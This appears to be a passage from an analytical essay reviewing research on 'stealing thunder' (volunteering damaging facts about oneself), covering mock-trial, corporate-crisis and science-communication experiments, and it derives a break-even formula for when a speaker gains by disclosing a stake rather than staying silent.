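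These results are a little surprising, since a dishonest politician could easily claim the same noble reasons. The researchers suggest that the explanation reminds readers that Brian could have kept quiet. But nobody in the story disputed his account of his motives, whereas the jurors in Dolnik and colleagues' study heard a lawyer do that. Nobody seems to have tested whether giving a reason for confessing still helps after an opponent offers a different explanation.

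### A volunteered fact may seem less serious

Williams gave Purdue News a second reason why the tactic works in court, saying that jurors think bad news "must not be so bad" if a lawyer is willing to bring it up. Klonoff and Colby's sponsorship theory predicts the opposite. Dolnik and colleagues' results favour Williams, since mock jurors reinterpreted the incriminating evidence and saw it as less damaging to the person who volunteered it.

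Kotowski traces the idea to the psychologist Solomon Asch, who argued in 1948 that a statement's meaning can change with its context. For example, a driver's drinks before an accident might suggest recklessness if the police report them, but an ordinary evening out if the driver mentions them. Kotowski's model combines this idea with the credibility explanation. Volunteering a fact makes the speaker more credible, greater credibility makes the fact seem less bad, and the audience is then easier to persuade.

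If this explanation is right, the tactic should fail when a fact leaves no room for a milder reading. It should also fail when the speaker clearly had no choice, because a lawyer who has to mention a conviction before the prosecutor does has not shown that the conviction is minor. A juror who learns that lawyers routinely admit bad facts to soften them can no longer treat an admission as evidence that the fact is mild. The tactic's failure in Dolnik and colleagues' trial therefore fits this explanation and the one based on honesty equally well.

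Kotowski's readers rated the damaging fact itself as worse, on average, when it was volunteered than when someone else exposed it, which is the opposite of what should happen if volunteering softens the fact. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), the average rating across his four volunteered versions of the legal story was 2.91, against 3.43 for the exposed version. The ratings were 2.74 against 3.03 in the job interview and 3.24 against 3.37 in the relationship story. The volunteered version was rated lower in eleven of the twelve separate comparisons.

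None of these differences was significant, and the twelve comparisons overlap as they did for credibility, so they are not strong evidence that volunteering a fact makes it seem worse. But they make it hard to believe that volunteering generally makes a fact seem milder. One possible reason is that an admission removes doubt about whether the fact is true. When an unnamed caller tells a bank manager that the applicant was once fired for theft, the caller may be mistaken, but the applicant presumably knows. In the mock trials, by contrast, there was little dispute that the defendant had the convictions or that the expert had given the earlier testimony, so only the seriousness of the fact was open to interpretation.

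The kind of wrongdoing may matter for the same reason. In *Should the shady steal thunder?*, Beldad and colleagues (2018) presented 273 Dutch participants with an organisation in crisis over either a harmful product or immoral conduct, revealed by the organisation itself or by someone else. When the crisis came from a harmful product, participants trusted the organisation more and were more willing to buy if it had disclosed the problem itself. A product fault can be an accident, so an organisation that reports it promptly may look careful. Immoral conduct is harder to explain innocently. The credibility explanation could also account for the difference, because prompt reporting shows competence, which a product fault calls into question.

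### Why vague confessions fail

The psychologist Timothy Brock's commodity theory (1968) holds that people value information more when it is hard to get, much as they pay more for scarce goods. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to confessions. When a speaker reveals a fact freely, it no longer looks like a secret, so people may think about it less and give it less weight. If someone else has to dig it up, it seems important because the speaker seems to have been guarding it.

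On this theory, a vague confession should fail because it leaves the interesting details hidden. Politicians often make such confessions, presumably hoping to get credit for candour while keeping the details to themselves. Nguyen and colleagues mention that George W. Bush admitted to past problems with drinking, presumably to soften any later news of his 1976 arrest for drunk driving, and that Bill Clinton admitted to causing pain in his marriage without describing any affair.

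Nguyen and colleagues tested stealing thunder in four studies. The first compared a general confession with a fully detailed one, and the second added a confession of medium detail. The third used all three with both a mild and a severe offence, to check whether a bare admission was enough when the offence was mild. The fourth looked at possible reasons for the effect. The detailed confession worked best. General and medium-detail confessions gave only weak and limited protection to the speaker's reputation for honesty, and the researchers could not detect any benefit to people's overall opinion of the speaker, even when they pooled the results.

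This is useful advice for anyone who plans to confess, but it doesn't show that scarcity is the reason. Nguyen and colleagues themselves point out that people might simply find a vague confession evasive. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues report that detailed confessors in the four studies seemed more transparent and remorseful, which suggests that participants were judging character rather than the value of information.

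Two other results fit poorly with the scarcity explanation. If people paid less attention to a volunteered fact, they should remember it less often. But at the end of Kotowski's booklet, 84% of the readers who had seen the damaging fact in the legal story could recall it, as could 98% in each of the other stories. It made no significant difference who had revealed it. Because nearly everyone remembered, the comparison is not very sensitive, but it gives the theory no support. The second result is the extra trust Brian earned by explaining why he had come forward, since his explanation added no detail about the donation. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that it might make the affair seem less secret. Commodity theory can be stretched in this way, but then almost anything more the speaker said would count in its favour.

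Disclosing details early also has a practical drawback. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite interviews in which crisis advisers said that organisations avoid it because they don't yet know all the facts and may have to correct themselves. But an organisation that waits for the details gives somebody else time to break the story.

### Does it work on people who think hard?

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model of persuasion distinguishes two ways of responding to a message. People who have the time and motivation weigh its arguments (the central route). Others rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems honest (the peripheral route), and disclosing an interest could be one of these cues.

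Howard, Brewer and Williams tested stealing thunder on mock jurors in 2006, in *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*. The damaging information was volunteered by the source, exposed by someone else, or absent, and the jurors' conditions either allowed careful thought or didn't. Volunteering the information reduced guilty verdicts only among jurors who could not think carefully. Those jurors found the source more credible and seem to have taken this as a reason to accept the source's arguments.

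Careful jurors had a good reason not to be swayed by the defence's disclosure. Whether the defence or the prosecution first mentions an old conviction has no bearing on whether the defendant committed the assault, and anyone who thinks about the evidence for long enough should notice this.

An earlier study points the other way. Kotowski reports that Ondrus and Williams found a larger benefit in 1995 among people who were free to concentrate than among people who were mentally busy. He also reports that people who enjoy thinking, as measured by a "need for cognition" questionnaire, did not respond to the tactic consistently. The 1995 result fits his suspicion that boredom had hidden the effect among his own readers. He thought close attention also explained the strong effect in Zablocki's dating experiment.

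The two studies may conflict because they asked participants different questions. The study by Ondrus and Williams involved a political candidate. A voter who thinks carefully about a candidate's confession may sensibly conclude that the candidate is more honest than most, which is a good reason to vote for them. A juror who thinks carefully about a defence lawyer's confession learns something about the lawyer, and perhaps about the defendant's candour, but almost nothing about the assault. If so, careful thought strengthens the effect where honesty is relevant to the judgment and weakens it where it isn't. No experiment seems to have tested this directly, and with one study on each side, the disagreement could also be chance.

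A speaker's honesty matters when listeners must decide whether to take a claim on trust, but much less when they can examine the evidence themselves. Fennis and Stroebe similarly guess that a company that volunteers bad news about itself will restore more trust among ordinary consumers, who are not much involved with it, than among its employees, who will look closely at the news because it affects them.

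### What if the audience already distrusts the speaker?

According to the credibility explanation, a confession helps because it is surprising, so it should help most when the audience expects the worst. Fennis and Stroebe tested this in two studies, each of which gave students a short history of a real company.

In the study with 71 students, a maker of paints and chemicals had spilled chemical waste into the Rhine. Either its chief executive or an environmental group announced this at a press conference. Older headlines on the same web page described either satisfied shareholders and a prize for innovation, or shareholder protests and a dismissed chief executive. In the study with 74 students, an insurance company had rejected almost all claims, including justified ones. Either its board announced this or the news outlet uncovered it. The company had either won an award for excellence or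 received a warning from the financial regulator. Students then rated the company's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

| Company and past reputation | Volunteered | Exposed | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical maker, poor | 2.83 | 2.31 | +0.52 |
| Chemical maker, good | 2.77 | 2.78 | −0.01 |
| Insurer, poor | 2.60 | 2.30 | +0.30 |
| Insurer, good | 3.01 | 3.16 | −0.15 |

Only the companies with poor reputations gained from going first. Students found the disreputable chemical maker as trustworthy as the reputable one after it announced its own spill. The disreputable insurer gained less and stayed well below the reputable one. Overall opinion of the insurer followed the same pattern. Going first raised the number of positive minus negative thoughts about the insurer from −2.19 to −0.90 if it had a poor reputation, but only from −0.24 to 0.00 if it had a good one.

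Fennis and Stroebe give two reasons for this. People don't expect a disreputable company to confess, so a confession is stronger evidence of its honesty. And a good reputation protects a company from suspicion of hiding things, even when someone else breaks the news. The studies can't separate these reasons, because neither study had a version without the bad news. If the spill did no harm to the reputable company, a confession had no harm to reduce, whatever students thought about the company's honesty.

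The evidence is also fairly thin. With about 18 students in each group, the contrast between good and poor reputations barely reached statistical significance in both studies. In the study of the insurer, five of the eight questions used to measure trustworthiness were about things like experience, expertise and innovation. This may be why an award-winning insurer that had cheated nearly all its customers still scored above the middle of the scale.

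A good reputation can leave a company better off whether it goes first or is exposed, and still make going first less useful to it. Fennis and Stroebe compared going first with exposure for the same kind of company. In their data on the insurer, the reputable company was ahead of the disreputable one by 3.01 to 2.60 after both had gone first, and by 3.16 to 2.30 after both had been exposed. Beldad and colleagues seem to disagree, because they found that when an organisation went first, people trusted it more and were more willing to buy from it if it had a good reputation beforehand. But they were comparing a reputable and a disreputable organisation that had both gone first, which doesn't show whether a good reputation makes going first more useful.

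The same caution applies to *Weathering the crisis*, in which customers strongly attached to a brand reacted more positively to its confession than weakly attached customers did. Attached customers probably react more positively to almost anything the brand does. Showing that attachment strengthens the tactic would also require knowing how customers reacted when someone else exposed the brand.

Other data give less support to the idea that distrusted speakers gain more from confessing first. If they did, Brian should have gained more from going first as a politician, the role in which participants trusted him less. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found no sign of this in six experiments. The test is imperfect, because a profession isn't a personal record and both versions of Brian had done something wrong. But Fennis and Stroebe's result needs repeating before anybody relies on it, because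 this dataset is much larger than theirs.

Even if the result holds, it may not help distrusted speakers in public life. Nobody in Fennis and Stroebe's stories accused the company of confessing for show. A poor reputation may make a confession more surprising, but it also makes that accusation easier to believe. In Dolnik and colleagues' study, the benefit disappeared once the opposing lawyer made that accusation to jurors.

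## Does it work when the damaging fact is a motive?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Most studies of stealing thunder concern things that people did, whereas critics of people who give warnings usually point to a salary, a grant or a circle of friends. The nearest evidence, from research on trust in scientists, suggests that accusations of bad motives do a lot of damage, and that scientists who state a personal commitment gain trust with some audiences and lose it with others. Scientists who admit mistakes do better, but admitting a mistake is different from disclosing a motive.

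### Acts and stakes

In the experiments described so far, the damaging facts were past acts. A defendant had old convictions, a job applicant had stolen money, a chemical maker had spilled waste into the Rhine and a politician's team had committed an offence over a prohibited donation. A person can regret an act, make amends and promise not to repeat it, and a listener who accepts the promise can put the matter aside. But a stake continues after it is disclosed. A researcher who admits to owning shares in her employer still owns them, and the admission applies to whatever she says next.

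A stake can also explain why someone makes an argument, which a past act usually doesn't. Jurors learned something about the defendant from his convictions, but the convictions didn't explain why his lawyer argued as he did. If a researcher's employer would profit from strict rules, that interest could explain why she calls for them, whether or not there is any danger. Whether listeners should discount her warning for this reason is a separate question. The job applicant told the bank what had happened, but when the researcher discloses her interest, listeners still have to guess how far it has influenced her, and she may not know herself.

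A scientist who admits an error seems less expert but more trustworthy, because she was candid. If she admits a stake instead, her candour still makes her seem more trustworthy, but the stake makes her seem less so, and the two effects may cancel out.

Acts and stakes aren't perfectly distinct. People can end a stake by selling their shares or leaving a job, although critics may still bring up the old tie, as the Townhall columnist did with a scholarship that Jacob Coxon had once held. An act can also hint at a motive. The expert witness in the asbestos trial had rejected his own method in an earlier case, which might make jurors suspect that he would say whatever the side calling him needed. Of the courtroom experiments, this one comes closest to testing the disclosure of a motive, and volunteering the fact worked. But the witness disclosed an old statement, for which he had an innocent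 explanation, rather than an interest in the outcome.

People already know about some interests before they are disclosed. Forehand and Grier (2003) studied firms that admit a profit motive, and Terwel and colleagues (2009) studied oil companies' stated reasons for storing carbon dioxide. Most people already assume that a company wants to make money, so a company that says so confirms what they think. But an academic who discloses a grant that nobody has heard of tells people something new.

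### What an accusation about motives costs

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, measured how much various accusations damage a scientific claim. They gave 439 American college students, and then 199 adults from 39 states, twelve short claims by named scientists. In one, a Dr. Martinez claimed that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Six claims stood alone, and the other six each came with a sentence that attacked the research, the scientist or both.

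Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose). The researchers compared each rating with the average for the same claim when it was presented alone. The table shows how many points support fell.

| What the extra sentence alleged | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
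| The scientist faked data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four accusations did about equal damage, and chance could account for the differences between them. Learning that the maker of the foot powder had paid Dr. Martinez as a consultant hurt his claim about as much as learning that he had invented his data. The conflict of interest weakened the claim by about 0.4 standard deviations among the students and 0.6 among the adults. Barnes and colleagues had wrongly predicted that criticism of the evidence would do more harm than an attack on the person alone.

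These falls seem to reflect doubt more than outright disbelief. One claim had an average rating of 3.03 on its own. A 0.6-point loss of support would move it to about 3.6, almost exactly the middle of the scale. On average, people who heard about a conflict of interest stopped favouring the claim but didn't go on to oppose it, which is enough for a critic who wants the public to ignore a warning.

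The two attacks on the scientist's competence did no statistically significant harm. Barnes and colleagues suggest that attacks on ability may matter less than attacks on integrity. They may be right, but the accusations also differed in how well supported they were. A team from an ethics committee had found the faked data, and the consultancy was a matter of fact, but the sloppiness was only other researchers' opinion.

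The results also complicate the contrast between acts and stakes. Faking data in an earlier paper is an act with no direct bearing on the foot powder, but it did at least as much damage as faking the foot powder data. Readers evidently took it as a sign of what kind of person the scientist was. Some acts therefore keep counting against a speaker, much as a stake does, and the clearest remaining difference is that a speaker can promise to stop the act.

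The questionnaire in this experiment presented the accusations as facts, without attributing them to anyone, and the scientist had no chance to reply. The claims were invented or obscure so that participants would not already have opinions about them. In public life a critic makes the accusation, and the audience can distrust the critic as well as the scientist.

Gierth and Bromme (2019), in *Attacking science on social media*, came closer to this with two exploratory studies of hostile user comments under Facebook posts. The posts made scientific claims about homeopathy, genetically modified organisms, refugee crime or childhood vaccinations, and the comments attacked the complexity of the subject, the research methods, the researchers' expertise or their motives. Participants' existing beliefs about the subject determined how they judged the comments, the claims and the source of the claims.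 The negative effects in the table above therefore probably apply best to people who have not yet made up their minds, who may be the majority when a danger is new.

Hostile comments can also hurt scientists without making any argument about motives. In a preregistered experiment with 1,246 participants, Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder found that uncivil comments harassing scientists lowered readers' trust (*The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science*). A scientist can't remove this effect by disclosing anything in advance, since the comments need not contain a fact.

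### Scientists who state their values

Barnes and colleagues measured how much being exposed damages a scientist, but Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, measured the damage from disclosing one's own values. They showed participants the last slide of a talk in Washington by an invented scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, who had spent decades studying the chemicals in consumer products. The talk was about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastic bottles and the linings of food cans that some scientists suspect of harming health. Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In some versions of the slide he first said that economic growth should be a top national priority, in others that public health should be, and in the rest he mentioned no values.

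The 494 participants, recruited online, then rated on a seven-point scale how far they trusted Spence to do things like report all sides of the research fairly. Compared with saying nothing, stating a belief in economic growth lowered their trust by 0.89 points, and stating a belief in public health lowered it by 0.46. In a second experiment, with 482 people, Spence recommended stronger or weaker regulation of BPA instead of assessing the science. Stating a belief in economic growth then lowered trust by 1.05 points. The drop for public health was 0.27, which could be due to chance. No group of participants in either experiment trusted him significantly more for stating his values, even when they shared them.

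Part of the loss of trust may come from the questions themselves. Two of the seven trust items asked whether Spence would let his political values affect his conclusions or his reading of other studies. Someone who has just learned what he values might well lower their answers to these without thinking him less honest. But he was also rated lower on the researchers' other scale, which asked how competent, honest and sincere he seemed. In the first experiment, that rating was 0.75 points lower when he disclosed valuing economic growth and 0.31 lower when he disclosed valuing public health.

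For a person who gives warnings, the most important result is that disclosing values lowered trust more, on average, when the conclusion suited those values. Elliott and colleagues split participants by their own priorities and by the conclusion they read, which gives eight comparisons in each experiment with a Spence who disclosed no values. In four of the eight, his conclusion suited his stated values, for example when he favoured growth and found BPA harmless. These disclosures lowered trust in him by an average of 1.0 points in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 when his conclusion went against his values. Some of the groups were small, with as few as 67 people spread over three versions of the slide, so the individual comparisons are unreliable.

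We would expect this pattern if people believe statements that go against a speaker's interest and discount those that serve it. That makes disclosing a stake less likely to help, because critics rarely mention a stake that conflicts with the speaker's claim. Sacks's charge against Anthropic depended on the warning serving the company's commercial interest. If Clark had volunteered that interest, he would have been in the same position as the version of Spence who values growth and finds the chemical safe.

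The overall penalty for stating values may be smaller than these figures suggest. In October 2021 another team repeated the first experiment with 988 American adults and a standard questionnaire on trustworthiness. Stating his values lowered Spence's rating by only 0.12 points out of seven, which could be due to chance, whereas the same analysis of the original data gives a drop of 0.52. The second study deserves more weight because its sample was larger. The team suggested that during the pandemic people had become used to hearing scientists call for protecting public health, but they didn't test this.

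The replication did find that it matters which value the scientist states. Based on the team's reported averages, Spence's trustworthiness rating was about 5.3 when he said he valued public health, 5.05 when he said nothing and 4.6 when he said he valued economic growth. The team's hypotheses didn't cover the fit between values and conclusions, so the evidence on fit, which matters most for people who give warnings, still comes from the original data.

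Economic growth is the more awkward of the two values for a scientist who studies health risks, and it sounds more like a commercial interest. Caring about public health is flattering, and advice to scientists about discussing their motives often concerns motives of that kind. In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, American adults read a medical scientist's first-person account of the values that led the scientist to develop AI for diagnosis. The article recommends that scientists share altruistic motives rather than their credentials or ambitions. That may be good advice, but sharing a noble motive isn't stealing thunder, because the motive isn't a damaging fact. It also gives critics something to attack. Sacks, for example, told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to stop claiming this kind of motive.

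A value isn't a financial stake either, since nobody pays Spence to believe in economic growth. Elliott and colleagues cite some evidence that when researchers disclose industry funding, people trust them less and think less of their research. Disclosure can therefore lower trust even when no critic is involved.

### Researchers with a personal connection to their topic

Critics also attack people who give warnings by arguing that they belong to a group with an agenda. The closest experiments on this are in *When research is me-search* (Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer, 2021). "Me-search" is a nickname for research on something that affects the researcher personally. German participants read a short proposal by a Dr. Lohr to study either how people treat queer colleagues at work (314 participants) or how people see vegans (307 participants). Dr. Lohr mentioned either being affected by the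 research, as a gay person or a vegan, or not being affected.

On average the disclosure did no harm. In the first study it raised trust in Dr. Lohr by a third of a standard deviation, and in the second it made no overall difference. But the average conceals two opposite reactions. The researchers measured how sympathetic each participant was to LGBTQ concerns or to veganism, and then estimated the effect of the disclosure for people one standard deviation above and below the average. They coded the two versions of the statement as −1 and +1, so the gap between the versions, in standard deviations, is twice the reported coefficient:

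$$d \approx 2\beta$$

| Topic and measure | More sympathetic readers | Less sympathetic readers |
|---|---|---|
| Queer employees, trust in the researcher | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Queer employees, credibility of future findings | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Veganism, trust in the researcher | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Veganism, credibility of future findings | +0.4 | −0.6 |

Only the −0.1 could easily be due to chance. The less sympathetic readers in the first study were not really hostile, since a score one standard deviation below the average was still 3.9 out of 6. In the second study the equivalent score was about 3.0, which is slightly unfavourable, and those readers did trust Dr. Lohr less because of the disclosure. Openly hostile readers might react even more strongly.

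The effect also extended beyond Dr. Lohr to the whole field of research on veganism. After reading about a vegan researcher, less sympathetic participants judged the field about half a standard deviation more harshly, and sympathetic ones judged it more kindly by about the same amount. If this carries over to people who warn of a danger, a speaker who discloses ties to a community may affect how audiences see colleagues who disclosed nothing.

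In the second study, the researchers asked participants what they thought about Dr. Lohr being personally affected. About half of the answers (48%) were negative and 17% were positive. The most common remark, in 60% of answers, was that such a researcher might be biased. Only 7% gave credit for transparency. If disclosing first works because people admire the candour, more of them would probably have mentioned it. However, people may not know what influences their judgments, and this group's ratings of Dr. Lohr hadn't fallen overall despite the negative comments.

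Altenmüller and colleagues explain the split as motivated reasoning. A personal connection can mean either that the researcher knows the subject well or that the researcher has an agenda, and people pick the reading that suits them. A criminal conviction has no such favourable reading, so disclosing a community tie has an advantage over disclosing a conviction, at least among people who like the community. Because people read the same tie differently, an experiment that reports only the average effect on a mixed audience could show no effect even if disclosure helped with half the audience and hurt with the other half.

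These studies have two limits as a guide to stealing thunder. Dr. Lohr always reported either being affected or not being affected, so the research doesn't show the effect of saying nothing. Denying a personal connection may itself help or hurt a scientist. The researchers also excluded participants who failed a check on what Dr. Lohr had disclosed (67 in the first study and 31 in the second), so the results describe people who noticed the disclosure, which many newspaper readers wouldn't.

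### Scientists who admit mistakes

There is more evidence on scientists who admit errors, and it is more encouraging. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) included the silent condition that the Dr. Lohr experiments lack. In the second study, participants read an interview in which a researcher, Dr. Kugler, described an old finding about groups. Depending on the version, he then said that he had doubts about it and would call it preliminary, said that he had no doubts and considered it definite, or said neither.

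On a six-point scale of integrity and benevolence, the researcher scored 5.00 when he admitted doubts, 4.79 when he said nothing and 4.23 when he denied having any. His expertise ratings were 5.14, 5.10 and 4.56. Denying doubts significantly lowered both ratings. Admitting them did not lower either, and the small gaps between admitting doubts and saying nothing could be chance. The first study had no silent condition, so most of the apparent benefit of admitting doubts there probably came from comparison with a researcher who sounded overconfident.

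Under the break-even formula, it therefore makes sense to volunteer such doubts even when exposure is unlikely. The same may not be true of a stake in the outcome. Doubt is part of a scientist's job, so an audience may see it as a sign of good work, but it wouldn't see a consultancy with a manufacturer that way.

A scientist's stated plans made a larger difference. Another part of the second study concerned a Dr. Ecker, who talked about reforms meant to make psychology more reliable, such as publishing data. His integrity and benevolence score was 4.98 when he intended to adopt them, 4.38 when he was undecided and 4.03 when he refused. A scientist whose methods were poor can promise to improve them, but someone with a stake has fewer ways to repair trust. She could give up the interest or submit her work to outside checks, but many people can't give up their stake without giving up the job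 that taught them about the danger.

Other experiments have tested what happens when a scientist admits an error that is already public. In five preregistered experiments, a total of 2,420 participants read a news article about a scientist whose finding had failed when an independent scientist tried to repeat it. The scientist admitted being wrong, maintained that the effect was real, or declined to comment. In the first two experiments, one about a psychologist and one about a professor of medicine, participants rated the scientist who admitted being wrong as more trustworthy than the others, in expertise as well as integrity and benevolence. The admission didn't significantly raise their trust in science or medicine generally.

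Here admission worked better than silence, whereas for Dr. Kugler it worked only as well. This is probably because nobody had challenged Dr. Kugler, so there was nothing to notice when he didn't mention any doubts. The other scientist faced a published failure, and a refusal to comment probably looked like evasion. Because an outsider had already revealed the failure, these experiments concern reputation repair rather than stealing thunder, and they provide little evidence about whether to speak before anyone asks.

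In a 2016 study by Hendriks and colleagues, as Altenmüller and colleagues describe it, participants thought a science blogger had less expertise but more integrity and benevolence after the blogger admitted an error in a post. The blogger had overgeneralised a result, which readers might take as carelessness. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that the researcher in their own first study did not seem less expert because he said that he now knew more about methods, which made the admission sound like progress.

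The blogger's tradeoff is worth making if the audience doubts the speaker's honesty more than their competence. Critics of people who warn of a danger mostly attack their honesty. Admitting earlier mistakes could therefore make such a speaker seem more honest, but it wouldn't answer a critic who says the speaker is paid to be alarmed.

### Which studies come closest

The table lists the experiments by how closely they resemble volunteering a stake, closest first, and shows which of the three standard conditions each included. The trial in the fourth row is the mock asbestos case.

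| Study | The fact about the speaker | Volunteered | Exposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott and colleagues | A political priority | Yes | No | Yes |
| Altenmüller and colleagues, on Dr. Lohr | A personal connection to the topic | Yes | No | No |
| Barnes and colleagues | A paid consultancy or similar tie | No | Yes | Yes |
| The asbestos trial | Earlier testimony against his own method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
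| Altenmüller and colleagues, on Dr. Kugler | Doubts about an old finding | Yes | No | Yes |
| The failed repetitions | A finding that proved wrong | No | Yes | No |

The study by Elliott and colleagues comes first because Spence discloses something lasting that could bias his conclusions, and the study includes a version in which he doesn't, for comparison. Barnes and colleagues used a real financial stake, which is closer to what critics allege, but they never had the scientist disclose it. Only the asbestos trial has all three conditions, and its damaging fact at most hints at a motive.

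The missing experiment would test one speaker with one warning and one stake, such as a grant or company shares, in all three conditions. Without it, we cannot calculate a break-even probability for a stake. Barnes and colleagues measured how much belief in a claim drops when a consultancy comes to light, and Elliott and colleagues measured how much trust in a person drops when that person states a value. Dividing the second drop by the first would mix different facts and different questions.

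Such an experiment would need participants from both sides of the argument, because the Dr. Lohr studies suggest the two sides' reactions could cancel out. It would also have to measure whether people believed the warning, as well as whether they trusted the speaker. The hardest choice would be what to have the critic say. A prosecutor can mention an old conviction and leave jurors to draw their own conclusions, but a critic who mentions a grant usually adds that it is the reason for the warning. Dolnik and colleagues' trial suggests such a remark could matter a great deal.

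## When is disclosure better than silence?

Disclosure is better than silence when listeners are likely enough to hear the damaging fact from a critic. Few studies include a speaker whose secret never comes out, and their results differ on how likely exposure must be. In some, volunteering the fact was better at any risk of exposure, and in others silence was.

### The break-even probability

The break-even formula is easier to extend if we write it in terms of losses. Let $L_V$ be the trust that a speaker loses by volunteering a fact, and $L_E$ the trust that the speaker loses if a critic exposes it. Volunteering is better when $p$, the chance that a given listener hears the fact from a critic, is above

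$$p^* = \frac{L_V}{L_E}$$

In an invented example, listeners rate a speaker's trustworthiness at 6.0 out of 7 if the fact never comes up, 5.4 if the speaker volunteers it and 4.5 if a critic exposes it. Volunteering lowers the rating by 0.6 points and exposure lowers it by 1.5, so the break-even chance of exposure, $p^*$, is 0.6/1.5, or 0.4. If the chance of exposure is 20%, silence lowers the rating by 0.3 points on average, half as much as volunteering. If the chance is 60%, silence lowers it by 0.9 points on average, and volunteering is better. An experiment without the silent condition would show only that speakers who volunteered the fact were rated 0.9 points higher than those who were exposed, which would seem to favor disclosure in both cases.

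Silence has a cost of its own when listeners notice it. If an interviewer asks who funds the speaker's work and the speaker changes the subject, listeners may trust the speaker less even if nobody ever supplies the answer. Call this loss $L_S$. Silence now costs $L_E$ with probability $p$ and $L_S$ the rest of the time, and the threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{L_V - L_S}{L_E - L_S}$$

With $L_S$ at 0.3, the threshold in the example falls from 0.4 to (0.6 − 0.3)/(1.5 − 0.3), or 0.25. If the speaker loses as much from visible silence as from volunteering the interest, the threshold is zero and they have nothing to gain by keeping quiet.

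A critic can also raise the threshold. The formulas so far treat the speaker's loss from volunteering as fixed, but a critic who can no longer reveal the fact may tell listeners that the disclosure was a manoeuvre. Suppose this raises the loss from 0.6 to 1.05 for listeners who hear the critic, and that nobody notices silence. The threshold is then the value of $p$ at which

$$0.6(1-p) + 1.05p = 1.5p$$

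which is about 0.57. In the mock trial by Dolnik and colleagues, the opposing lawyer's remark about the tactic removed the whole benefit. In that case a speaker loses 1.5 points whenever a critic turns up, with or without a disclosure, and a speaker who disclosed also loses 0.6 when no critic does. Volunteering then never pays, unless listeners notice silence and dislike it more than the disclosure.

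Average trust may also be the wrong measure, because a legislator might act on advice only from people she trusts above a certain level. If that level is 5.0 in the invented example, a speaker who discloses is safe at 5.4, while a silent speaker fails if exposure lowers trust to 4.5. Disclosure then makes sense even when the risk of exposure is low. But if the level is 5.5, disclosure is certain to fail and only silence could succeed.

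### The chance of exposure depends on the listener

The probability in the formula is the chance that a particular listener hears the fact from a critic, which may be much lower than the chance that the fact becomes public. At a hostile legislative hearing, the chance is close to 1, because opponents have researched the witness and everybody in the room will hear what they found. If the same person writes a newsletter for a few hundred readers who follow none of the critics, the chance might be 5%. With a threshold of 0.4, the speaker should disclose the interest at the hearing but would lose less trust by leaving it out of the newsletter.

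That advantage may not last. If each issue of the newsletter carries an independent 10% chance that a given reader will come across the criticism, the chance that the reader has seen it after five issues is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. A disclosure at the hearing also goes on the public record, so subscribers may learn that the writer told legislators something the newsletter left out. And a warning that starts to influence policy attracts critics, which makes exposure more likely just when listeners' trust matters most.

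### What studies with all three conditions imply

In the two mock trials by Williams and colleagues, volunteering the fact did some harm but less than exposure, so disclosure was better than silence only if the risk of exposure was above some threshold between 0 and 1. In the unpublished election studies, volunteering a scandal did hardly any harm, so disclosure would have been better than silence even at a small risk of exposure.

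Zablocki's dating study gives the result most favourable to disclosure. Compared with silence about the disease, disclosing it raised the share of people who agreed to a date by 10 percentage points, and exposure lowered it by 10. The ratio of the loss from volunteering to the loss from exposure is therefore −1, and a negative threshold means that volunteering is better even if the fact would never have come out.

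The table sets this beside Kotowski's three stories, using the average of his four volunteered versions.

| Situation and outcome | Lost by volunteering | Lost by exposure | Threshold $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zablocki, agreed to a date (%) | −10 | 10 | −1.0 |
| Relationship story, credibility | −0.19 | 0.20 | −0.9 |
| Legal story, credibility | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| Job interview story, credibility | 0.79 | 1.22 | 0.65 |
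| Relationship story, persuasiveness | 1.1 | 8.6 | 0.1 |
| Job interview story, persuasiveness | 22.5 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Legal story, persuasiveness | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Only the job interview story produced losses large enough to make the threshold meaningful. In the legal story, exposure barely hurt the speaker, so a tiny change in any of the averages would change the threshold completely. For the job applicant's credibility, the threshold is plausibly between about 0.45 and 0.85, given sampling error. An applicant who had once lost a job for theft would need at least about a one-in-two chance of discovery to come out ahead by volunteering it. The chance is easily that high at a bank that runs background checks. But the threshold for persuasiveness is above 1, so silence was the better choice even if discovery was certain, although the difference between volunteering and exposure on that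 measure could be due to chance.

Zablocki's figures are less reliable than they look. According to Struthers and McMinn (2012), in *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation*, a woman working for the researcher flirted with men who were waiting for an experiment to begin, and asked them out. In the exposed version, the man saw her pill bottle, which was labelled as a herpes medicine. No critic accused her of anything, so this version resembles an accidental discovery more than an attack. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, because the sample was small. Even with 30 men in each group, chance could easily shift the gap between 70% and 60% by 20 points in either direction. Accounts of the study also conflict, since Kotowski calls the disease curable and herpes is not.

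A later dating study found the opposite. In 2008 Law told participants that a potential sexual partner had HIV, and varied whether the man or someone else revealed it. According to Struthers and McMinn's summary, participants found him far more desirable when nobody mentioned HIV, and who revealed it made no significant difference. That puts the threshold near 1. But the formula counts only the speaker's standing. A sexual partner has a right to know about HIV whatever the chance of discovery, and people deciding whether to act on a warning may have a similar claim to know who pays the person giving it.

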